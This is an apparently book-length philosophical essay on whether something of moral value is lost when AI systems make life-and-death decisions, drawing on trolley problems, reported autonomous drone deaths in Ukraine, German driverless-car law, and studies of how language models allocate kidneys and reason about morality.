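# What is lost when AI makes life-and-death decisions

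## The question and the cases that test it

AI systems have begun to make life-and-death decisions that people such as soldiers and drivers used to make. Much of the worry is that they will make mistakes. Another worry, which is harder to state, is that something of moral value is lost even when the machine makes no mistake. Philosophers test worries like this on imaginary cases, and the simplest test compares two versions of the same accident.

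A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A woman standing beside a switch sees them, sees one man on a side track, and realises that she has no time to warn anybody. She turns the trolley, and the man dies and the five live. In a second case, a controller with cameras and a trained model replaces the woman. It detects five people ahead and one to the side, and moves the rails, with the same result.

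If turning the trolley was the right thing to do, what, if anything, is morally worse about the second version? One natural answer is that nothing is. The man dies in both versions, and hearing that a person had chosen his death would hardly comfort his family. Another answer is that in the second version no one at the junction grasps that a human life is at stake, and that this is bad apart from his death.

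Two versions like these form a matched pair because they have the same facts, verdict and deaths, and differ only in whether a person or a machine decides.

### The switch and the footbridge

The trolley problem comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, a 1967 paper by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. The doctrine in her title holds that one may sometimes cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. Foot used unusual cases to look for a better explanation of such differences. In another case, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the party behind him has a stick of dynamite. She proposed that the duty not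 to injure people is stronger than the duty to aid them. The tram driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few people as he can.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976. In the same paper, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020), she removed the side track and put a footbridge over the line, so that the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off the bridge into its path. Some recent versions give him a heavy backpack instead. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) replaced Foot's driver with a bystander at a switch, which is the version most people now know. A driver who does nothing kills five people with his tram, while a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. Foot's explanation therefore doesn't cover the bystander, yet turning the trolley still seems permissible.

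Most people approve of throwing the switch, according to Joshua Greene in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*. The teacher writing in Jacobin has never had more than two or three students in a class disagree with Foot about the runaway trolley. Thomson thought that John Taurek, a philosopher who doubted that the numbers should count, might tell the bystander to flip a coin. But most people think it would be wrong to topple the man from the footbridge, the New Statesman (2025) reports. In a Tanner Lecture, Frances Kamm discusses a doctor who could kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five patients. That also seems wrong, and nonconsequentialists, who deny that the greater good always settles what one may do, cite the case in support of their view.

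One person dies and five live in every one of these cases, so if the usual verdicts are sound, the count of deaths cannot be all that matters. This leaves room for a moral difference between the woman and the controller. It does not show that there is one. Between the switch and the footbridge something changes for the victim, whose body becomes the brake. Between the woman and the controller nothing visible changes for him at all, and whoever thinks the controller's version worse has to find the difference somewhere else. (A robot on the footbridge is a puzzle of its own.)

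### What might be missing

A life-and-death decision is a choice that determines who lives and who dies, or that greatly changes someone's chances of survival. Delegation means arranging for an AI system, rather than a person, to decide the individual case. In the junction case, somebody installed the controller, perhaps years earlier, and nobody made a choice on the day. One can fairly ask whether the installer had in effect already decided, but the installer did not know about this man or these five people.

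A moral loss is something of moral value that is absent because no person made the decision. Delegating a decision can involve such a loss without being a mistake. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but the promise still counted, which is why the friend should get an apology. Philosophers call this a pro tanto reason, meaning one that always counts but can be outweighed. A person can likewise hold that every delegated killing involves a moral loss and that some killings should still be delegated because the machine would save many more lives. People arguing about AI often confuse these two claims, treating evidence of fewer deaths as proof that nothing is lost, or treating the loss as proof that nobody may delegate.

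Such a loss might lie in the person who acts. Suppose the woman at the switch turned the trolley because she hated the man on the side track, and used saving the five as an excuse. The outcome is the same, but most of us would think much worse of her. Her motive is an agent-centred feature, a morally relevant fact about the one who acts. Patient-centred features are morally relevant facts about the one acted upon, such as whether the man has a right not to be killed or had agreed to take the risk.

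Whether delegation wrongs the man on the track depends on which sort of feature it removes. If only agent-centred features go missing, the controller's version may lack something admirable without giving the man any complaint. If he has a claim that another person should consider his life before ending it, delegation wrongs him even when the decision is correct. The description of the matched pair cannot settle whether he has that claim. It seems to hold all the patient-centred features fixed, since he stands in the same place with the same rights, but the two sides dispute whether one of those rights is a right to a human decider.

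### Defects that engineering could remove, and losses that it could not

Many complaints about AI decisions concern defects that a better system might not have. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. By her account, it wrongly marked Black people as high risk more often than white people, and wrongly marked white people as low risk more often than Black people. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms. Opacity, the difficulty of finding out why a system gave the answer it did, is another defect of this kind. Such defects may be very hard to remove, and may be reason enough not to use a given system now, but they are not reasons to reject a machine without them.

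The line is less clear than this suggests. Susienka points out that a bank may tune a lending system to avoid bad loans even if it then turns away people who would have repaid. Greater accuracy would not settle which mistake is worse, so somebody has to choose. The controller at the junction is likewise "always right" only by a standard that someone gave it, such as that five lives outweigh one. Imagining a faultless machine therefore also means assuming that its makers chose the right standard, which engineering cannot guarantee. That assumption seems fair in a thought experiment, because the woman at the switch needs a standard too.

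Even granting all of that, Susienka finds "a moral gap that remains even if the decision is correct". She thinks that someone who receives a life sentence, or learns that an insurer will not cover a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. But she bases her argument on relationships that already carry duties, like those of a doctor to a patient or a judge to a defendant, in settings where there is usually time to think. She treats weapons and vehicles as a separate inquiry. The woman at the switch and the man on the track are strangers, and there are only seconds to decide, so the claim that something is lost in their case would need further support.

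The matched pair is useful because it excludes defects that a machine could have but need not have. The machine gives the right verdict, so error cannot explain any remaining objection, and neither can bias if it would have given the same verdict whoever stood on the track. Someone whose unease vanishes on hearing this was worried about reliability, which is a reasonable worry but a separate one from moral loss. If the unease remains, it may be a response to a moral loss. It may also be habitual distrust, since it is hard to feel sure that a machine is always right merely because a philosopher has stipulated it.

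Foot worked in much the same way. In a passage quoted in *Case Study 2* (2007), a Harvard course handout, she proposes setting up parallel cases to "isolate" one issue in the abortion debate from the others. A known weakness of this method is that a factor can matter in one setting and not in another. Even if nothing seems lost when an AI makes the decision at a trolley switch, something might still be lost when it makes the decision in a courtroom, where the person whose life is at stake can speak and expects somebody to listen.

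A single pair of cases also leaves out effects that build up over many decisions. One controller at one junction does not change how people feel about living among such machines, set a precedent for the next and more doubtful use, or change the people who used to decide. Susienka argues that handing over grave decisions wears down the deciders' own capacities. A hospital or court that delegated such decisions for twenty years might find that nobody on its staff could still make them. These effects are serious and may matter more in practice than anything the matched pair can reveal. But they depend on how widely and for how long people delegate, so someone could accept all of them and still think that the controller's turn of the switch, taken alone, was exactly as good as the woman's.

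### Deaths from autonomous drones in Ukraine

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, already provide real cases alongside the imaginary trolley problems. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that such weapons have killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. He relies on two news reports for these deaths, and the evidence behind them is of uneven strength. Some autonomous weapons have existed for years. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) includes the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome in this class because people can hardly monitor and react at the machines' speed.

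The account of the soldiers' deaths comes from a June 2026 *New Scientist* report on a test some two years earlier, and its source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026) relays his account that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for targets on its own. The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that people later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit one truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes,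 and officially Ukraine does not field such systems. Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions have kept the project from going further. The claim therefore rests on the word of one man with a stake in the industry and an inference from later flights, though Castellanos-Jankiewicz's commentary states without qualification that at least two combatants died.

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are much better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *The New York Times* reported in August that an experimental AI system had been flying the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe this. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included this one gave off no radio signals.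 Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The one from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could see its stored images of the terrain and the code for the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. All of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, the evidence is consistent, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Nvidia confirmed the make of the computers from the photographs.

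Castellanos-Jankiewicz is nearly right that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but according to news accounts they also chose the gas station and left the drone to pick its final target there, probably a propane tank. The drone then failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target. Neither a person nor a machine decided that these three people should die. The case is therefore a poor test of moral loss, because the deaths resulted from a contingent navigation failure, and a human pilot might have hit the same building. The 2024 test, if it happened as Kokhanovskyy describes, is a better case, since the machines selected the men they killed, although their instruction to attack whatever they found in an area left them little to decide.

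Such weapons are not yet common. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026 described select instances but no widespread rollout. The nations there agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

### Other settings

War is an unusual place to look for a moral loss, because soldiers may kill enemy soldiers on purpose and hardly anyone else may kill at all. A driverless car is closer to the controller at the junction. Its software has to brake or swerve in a fraction of a second, and the people in its path are mostly strangers who never agreed to the risk. In organ allocation, and in an intensive care unit with one bed left, the choice is whom to save, and the patient not chosen dies of an illness. Sentencing is strictly a life-and-death decision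 only where there is a death penalty, or where releasing a prisoner changes someone else's chance of being killed. But the case for a human decider is perhaps easiest to feel there, because the defendant is standing in front of the judge. An argument that depends on what a judge owes a defendant may have little force for a car and a pedestrian.

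## Whether the decision disappears or moves to the designers

The claim that something moral is lost when an AI system settles who dies depends on no person having made the decision. A sceptic can reply that somebody chose what the controller at the junction should count, tested it and wired it to the rails. Perhaps people still make the life-and-death decision, only earlier and in general terms. If so, the moral loss does not occur, because a person has still decided.

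Set out in steps, this relocation objection runs:

1. What the system does in a given case follows from the facts of the case and from choices that people made in designing, training and deploying it.
2. People whose choices lead to an outcome in this way have decided that outcome.
3. So people have decided who dies in every case the system settles.
4. Nothing of moral value depends on when a person decides, or on whether the person decides one case or thousands at once.
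5. So delegation involves no moral loss.

How plausible this is depends a good deal on how the machine works.

### One crash, settled three ways

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Basl and Behrends describe a car travelling down a street when a group of pedestrians runs out in front of it. The car can avoid them only by turning, which will kill a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Suppose the car turns and that pedestrian dies.

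A human driver at the wheel would have about a second to react. She might see movement and wrench the wheel round without noticing the man at all, though we would still say that she decided. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair (2023) points out in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the law has so far had to accept the outcome of such crashes more or less as fate, because a split-second reaction is nothing like a considered decision. If that is right, the human driver hardly makes a decision either. Unlike the woman at the switch, most drivers in a crash have no time to realise what is at stake.

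Now suppose that an engineer has written a rule to steer towards the smaller number of people if a collision is unavoidable. The engineer, and whoever approved the rule, decided that smaller groups should bear the danger. They had never heard of this man, so they did not decide that he should die, but his death follows from the rule once he is standing there. The relocation objection is strongest here, because a person thought about this kind of choice, picked an answer, and knew that somebody might die as a result.

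In the remaining version, nobody wrote the car's response. Basl and Behrends compare machine learning to training a dog. A trainer cannot wire a dog's brain to obey "sit", so she gets the dog to sit and rewards it until it does so on command. Developers likewise give the system examples with the desirable outputs marked, and it extrapolates to new situations. They imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. One wants to leave them out, because they are rare and training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving. The other thinks the car's behaviour in such crashes is too important to leave out of its training. If the first programmer wins, the car will still do something when pedestrians run into the road, but nobody will have chosen what. It might even hit a larger group instead of a smaller one. Both programmers could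 accept that and still want to save as many lives as possible, because a car that does badly in this rare case may kill the fewest people overall.

In that version the programmers decided on the mix of examples and the company decided to put the car on the road. Neither decided that it should turn towards the man. Their choices did lead to the turn, but someone who rolls a die has decided to roll it and has not decided on a six. So it is false that people whose choices lead to an outcome have always decided it. (If the developers ran the finished car through simulated crashes, saw what it did and released it anyway, they would be much closer to the engineer with the rule.)

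An AI system can kill someone without anyone having made much of a decision. In 2018, a self-driving vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), the system kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and its software made no allowance for jaywalkers. One may well blame the developers for that omission, but nobody had weighed her life against anything.

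### Premeditation

Even when an engineer has clearly made the decision, making it in advance may change the moral character of the act. In New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), the philosopher Patrick Lin argues that we can forgive a driver who swerves into another car in panic, without forethought or malice. When a driverless car swerves the same way, it follows a response that a programmer scripted or the system learned beforehand. Lin therefore thinks the act is closer to "premeditated injury" than to an accident, and he notes that premeditation is considered morally worse and that courts judge it more severely.

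Lin is right that forethought removes an excuse, since an engineer with two years and a simulator cannot plead, as a driver can, that she had no time to think. Still, "premeditated injury" seems too strong. People who premeditate an injury usually have a victim in mind, whereas the engineer would be glad if the crash rule never ran. A learned response may also be fixed in advance without anyone having thought about it. If its developers did wrong, their fault was closer to negligence.

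The airbag may be a better comparison. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, held that a death from an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but that the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise such risks. Designers have time to think, which raises the standard of care they owe but also makes it possible for them to meet it.

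Lin's main example is about lane position rather than a crash. A driverless car is in the middle lane with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. It could keep to the centre, edge away from the truck, or edge away from the small car because its occupants are more vulnerable. Each choice is defensible, but edging away from the truck shifts some risk onto the people in the small car, who never agreed to it and don't know about it. A human driver does whatever feels comfortable, whereas a developer decides for a whole fleet, often without stating or defending the judgement. Lin complains that developers are in this way "unwittingly crafting public policy".

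### Setting a policy and judging a case

It is harder to test the claim that nothing of value depends on when a person decides or how many cases the decision covers, because a policy differs from a judgement about a single case in several ways, and some of the differences are improvements.

People who set a policy do not know who the victims will be. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thought that this could justify programming cars to minimise the number of victims, provided that it lowered the risk to every road user equally. Before anyone could tell who would be sacrificed, the policy would have been in the interests of everyone, including those people. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Kirchmair reaches a similar view using John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which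 people choose rules without knowing their own position. Road users who do not know whether they will be in the larger or smaller group have reason to protect the larger one.

This anonymity is mostly a gain, because nobody setting the policy can spare a friend or take a dislike to the man on the sidewalk. But the condition that everyone's risk should fall equally is strict. Someone who usually walks alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who crosses the road with a crowd of commuters, so the policy may benefit him less.

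Time and public scrutiny are clearer gains from moving the decision to designers. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, Duncan MacIntosh (2016) stresses that programmers can work without the urgency of a real emergency, while colleagues check the work, overseers look for bias and interest groups give their views. A driver has none of these advantages, but designers don't get public scrutiny automatically either. Kirchmair, for instance, recalls a Mercedes representative announcing that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety before that of pedestrians, which was a policy about who should live from a company with a commercial interest in the choice.

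When designers set a policy in advance, no person considers the details of each case and asks whether the rule still makes sense, even though a car's sensors may pick up more about the scene than any driver could. On the road this loss is probably small, since a driver with one second to react learns almost nothing about the people in front of her. It would be much larger if a policy replaced a judge who had listened to a defendant for a week. The claim that it makes no difference whether a person decides one case or thousands is therefore more plausible for cars than for courts.

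### The German commission and the law since

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered how much of a life-and-death decision anyone may settle in advance. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop. The commission published twenty rules in June 2017. The eighth states that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. The commission concluded that nobody can standardise such choices or program them so that the result is beyond ethical question, and that software cannot replace a "responsible driver with the moral capacity to make correct judgements".

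In Germany a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. The commission argues that courts judge culpability afterwards, in view of the special circumstances, and that such a judgement cannot readily serve as an instruction for future cars. This seems right, since an excuse granted in advance is a permission. But it shows only that engineers cannot copy their rules from what courts forgive. Kirchmair makes the same distinction. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler asked whether to punish a driver who could not stop and could only steer towards one victim or another, and answered "certainly not", but a lawmaker deciding how cars should behave faces a different question.

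The commission also worried that taking the decision away from the driver is itself a loss. A driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and could drive off the cliff to save them. In a highly automated car, the programmer or the learning system would make that choice. Even if the choice were correct, it would remain an "external decision", and people would no longer govern themselves when their own lives were at stake. This is a serious concern for the driver, but it doesn't apply to the children, or to the man on the sidewalk in the earlier case, because someone else was always going to make the decision about them.

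The commission was less sure how much the number of victims should matter. It prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, and they asked for more research.

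Parliament then left open whether a car should save the greater number of people. The Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 requires an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. When the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. As Kirchmair notes, the act contains neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor any duty to save the greater number. A 2022 decree, issued in response to the Mercedes announcement, forbids prioritizing the car's occupants over people outside it. The European Union's technical rules of the same year include a similar provision and also contain no rule on the number of victims.

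*Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a May 2026 paper from the German parliament's research service, still described the accident-avoidance rule in the terms of 2021. Driverless cars may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved, and there are not yet many such areas. Each car must have a human technical supervisor who can shut it down or approve a manoeuvre. The law also requires the car to check any manoeuvre the supervisor sets, and to stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people.

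German law does not specify whether a car that must hit either two people or three should hit the two. Kirchmair concludes that the choice falls to private companies, which have little to gain from announcing an answer. If a company leaves the matter to the system's training, then no one has decided, although parliament, the company and the engineer each could have. The relocation objection, that the decision moves to the designers, assumes that someone else must make the decision when the driver no longer does.

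### Do trolley cases fit driverless cars?

Some writers think this discussion rests on a false picture of the technology. Heather Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected driverless cars to rely on something like a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step with incomplete knowledge. The car never knows its exact situation. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and revises it as it makes observations. A policy maps beliefs to actions. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

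On this account, a self-driving car makes a stream of small adjustments under uncertainty. It never faces a single choice between five people and one, and no engineer could plan for such a choice. Training a car on trolley cases would take hundreds or thousands of repetitions with the right answer already marked, which doesn't help people who disagree about that answer. LaCroix adds that researchers who score a car's ethics against public replies to crash dilemmas, such as those in the Moral Machine survey, are measuring agreement with average opinion.

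Lin replies, in a passage Roff quotes, that a thought experiment can isolate an assumption, such as whether numbers matter, however rare the case is. Basl and Behrends point out that thought experiments can also include uncertainty, since one can imagine a switch with an 80 percent chance of diverting the trolley. But they think enthusiasts for trolley cases draw the wrong lesson from them. If the switch case supports saving the most lives, they argue, that principle should guide the whole design and training of the car, which may not mean sparing the larger group in a particular crash.

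Roff seems largely right about engineering. The matched pair has a different purpose, though, which is to test whether anything is missing when we take for granted where the car steers. Her account does cast doubt on the idea that the machine makes a decision we can compare with the woman's. There may be only a series of bets about speed and angle, based on rewards that someone chose long before. Choosing those rewards is still a human decision, because setting how bad a collision is compared with a late arrival is a judgement about people's lives, even if it names nobody.

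### Soldiers, officials and other deputies

MacIntosh sees little philosophical difficulty here. He argues that deploying a robot is ethically much like sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case we give a task to an agent we do not then directly control, and we have long had legal and moral rules for doing this. Legislators make the law, and the police apply it but cannot rewrite it. Some officials have hardly any discretion. When a checklist determines which refugees a country admits, MacIntosh says, the people scoring it are in effect very slow cogs in a machine that policymakers designed.

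The comparison with soldiers gives less support than it appears to for the objection that the decision merely moves to the designers. When a commander sends a soldier to clear a building, she makes one decision, and the soldier still has to make another when he finds a man in the doorway. Sending him adds a second person who decides, and he can see the actual situation. If she sends a robot instead, she still makes her decision, but there is no soldier to decide what to do about the man.

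MacIntosh's example of the clerk suits his argument better. If she would have scored the form the same way whatever it contained, replacing her with software removes almost nothing. But perhaps once in ten years she would have warned someone that following the checklist would send a man back to be killed. MacIntosh accepts something close to this. He says that part of knowing what law is is knowing that one should sometimes break it, and that a robot that obeyed blindly would not fully understand the law it was applying. He also sees no obvious limit to what designers could eventually build, so he would expect a good enough machine to warn someone too.

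## Moral judgement, mercy and the power to refuse

A clerk who refuses to follow a checklist because it would send a man back to be killed understands something that the checklist leaves out. MacIntosh expected that a good enough machine could understand it too. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argued that no machine ever could. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold however accurate the weapons became. Besides an argument about acting for the right reasons, they argued that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules and that a machine can only follow rules.

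### Judgement without rules

The version in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it out as a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

The second premise owes most to the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct was, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Trying to write a code for the controller at the junction shows what he meant. "Turn towards the smaller number" handles the switch, but it would also have Kamm's doctor kill a healthy person for his organs, so one adds "unless this means using somebody's body to save the rest". If the man on the footbridge is begging to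 be pushed because his children are among the five, the code may need an exception for consent, and then another for consent given in a panic. Each repair requires some of the judgement that the code was meant to replace, because somebody has to notice that the last version went wrong.

Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgement uses general principles at all. But Purves and colleagues also find support among philosophers who accept such principles. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody could write rules of conduct that need no exceptions, and the rule-consequentialist Brad Hooker grants that it can take sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies. So a modest form of the second premise is plausible, namely that no list of rules a person could write down would always give the right answer.

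Purves and colleagues mention several things that judgement might require if it is something other than applying rules, without choosing among them. One is phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the one who judges. Another is the ability to reach wide reflective equilibrium, by adjusting verdicts on particular cases and general principles until they fit each other. A third is practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a situation calls for. They think all of these are out of reach for a programmed machine, partly because of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human skill.

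Leaving the choice open weakens their case, because machines are closer to some of the candidates than to others. Reflective equilibrium is a procedure, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, already do something like it. If someone gives a model a principle and then a counterexample, it will usually propose a revised principle. Consciousness may well be beyond any computer, but if consciousness is what machines lack, the argument no longer has much to do with rules, since a conscious being could follow rules slavishly and an unconscious system might manage without them.

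### Systems that learn from examples

The first premise has held up less well than the second. The weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind could not diagnose an illness or hold a conversation, but language models can do both. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and then from feedback on their answers, rather than looking up verdicts in a list of moral principles. Companies may also train them on written principles, but no one has written down what they should reply in each case.

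Philosophical Disquisitions raised this objection in 2015, giving machine learning as one way round the problem. McDowell's claim was about moral principles that people could state. A defender of the argument might reply that a trained network is still a rule, because it is a fixed set of numbers that turns each input into an output. That is true in one sense of "rule", but the argument then uses the word in different senses in different premises. The rules inside a network are instructions for multiplying and adding, and they contain nothing about promises or killing. Nerve cells follow the laws of chemistry too, and hardly anyone concludes that people cannot make moral judgements. To repair the argument, one would have to show that no computation could match good judgement, and McDowell's hard cases give no reason to believe that.

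Purves and colleagues wanted a claim that would hold for AI "into perpetuity", and this one doesn't. A weaker worry remains that a system trained on examples may reproduce people's verdicts without judging anything. Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that making a moral judgement involves stepping back from one's own motives. A person can ask whether what she wants to do would be good, and her answer can change what she does. A system trained to predict human verdicts can't step back from the verdicts it learned. If it had been trained in a slave-owning society, it would probably have learned to approve of slavery, whereas abolitionists who grew up with the same examples came to reject them.

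Few of their neighbours did the same. People differ in their ability to step back from what they have learned, and most of us seldom use it. Sparks claims that nobody yet knows how to build this ability into a machine, not that machines could never have it.

### Who gets the kidney

Researchers have compared how people and language models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The choice is a good test of judgement that can't be reduced to rules, because several factors clearly matter and nobody agrees on how to combine them.

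For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public. Each participant imagined serving on a hospital committee, chose between two patients in three cases, and explained each choice. The patients differed in ways such as the years of life they stood to gain, their dependents, their time on the waiting list and their past crimes. Two of the three pairs were the same for everyone. In one, 14 of the 20 participants chose the same patient, and in the other, 12 did.

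The participants often seemed to follow rules. Some counted up the points in each patient's favour, and others went by the single feature they thought most important. But they bent these rules readily. One participant valued time on the waiting list but thought a newcomer with a year to live should come before someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less. Another refused to count having two children for more than having one, because losing a parent is an enormous harm in either case. Four changed their minds while explaining themselves, and six were unsure of their decisions. A participant who chose a parent with ten years to gain over a childless patient with twenty added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

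Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put similar choices to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers gave each model 14 pairs of patients, 60 times each, and compared its choices with people's answers to the same questions. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, but often disagreed about dependents. The models' answers also varied far less than people's. About 17 percent of the human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent for the models.

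A second experiment tested how the models combined different considerations. Most of the 289 human participants tended to favour a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek chose the younger patient every time. McDowell might have expected this rigidity from a machine that followed a written code, but these models had learned from examples.

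The researchers then gave both people and models the option to flip a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, and the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of any model, but still much less than people. Changing the option's wording to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. When the researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, the best model's accuracy in predicting people's forced choices rose from 58 to 77 percent. The retrained models also started flipping coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

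The uniformity is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's answers vary partly because different people hold different views, and one person with firm views would also answer the same way 60 times. The models' reluctance to flip a coin is better evidence about their judgement. Somebody has to get the kidney, and a committee that always flipped a coin would be avoiding its job, but a decider that almost never finds such a choice too close to call seems to be missing something about it. Some models were also swayed by the order in which the two patients were described, which is no reason to prefer either. Swapping the order changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 36 percent of the pairs but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer models may do better on all of this.

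In the interviews, 13 of the 20 participants thought that AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. One liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math", so that people would not have to feel guilty about the result. Another thought the scariest prospect was a system with no sense that a person's life has value. Twenty volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but the two remarks illustrate the disagreement well, because feeling guilty about the result may be part of sensing that a person's life has value.

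### Newer tests of moral competence

Acceptable answers are weak evidence of judgement, because a model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Researchers call this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a recent distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. The distinction comes from a *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, these researchers want evidence of competence before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as allocating organs.

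The evidence so far on how well AI models reason about morality is mixed. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' answers to moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers, and leading models covered roughly 60 to 75 percent of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar argue that this is unfair, because a good answer need not mention every consideration. They asked models to write checklists instead. Those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points and included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

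Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than sceptics believed. They make a persuasive case that models know about moral considerations. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 percent of the philosophers' points in the same test. If it comes so close to far more capable models, the test probably measures familiarity with the considerations that usually come up more than the ability to weigh them.

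Other studies find problems at that later stage. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models nearly always justified their choices in the language of the highest stages of moral development, and that some models' justifications did not match their choices. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests give the model a scenario in which the morally important features already stand out, and do not properly check whether it can tell when it needs more information. A clerk reading a refugee's file has to find the important features unaided. Current evidence suggests that models can list what matters in a dilemma about as well as experts can, but it is less clear that they weigh it consistently or notice it without being asked.

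### What understanding adds to a correct verdict

Suppose that a future model passes every test of this kind. Purves and colleagues distinguish between empirical mistakes, such as misidentifying a target, practical mistakes, such as acting too late, and moral mistakes. In a matched pair the machine makes none of these, so the only question left is whether the woman's understanding of what she is doing has any value of its own. Purves and Jenkins later conceded, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a person or a machine kills a soldier.

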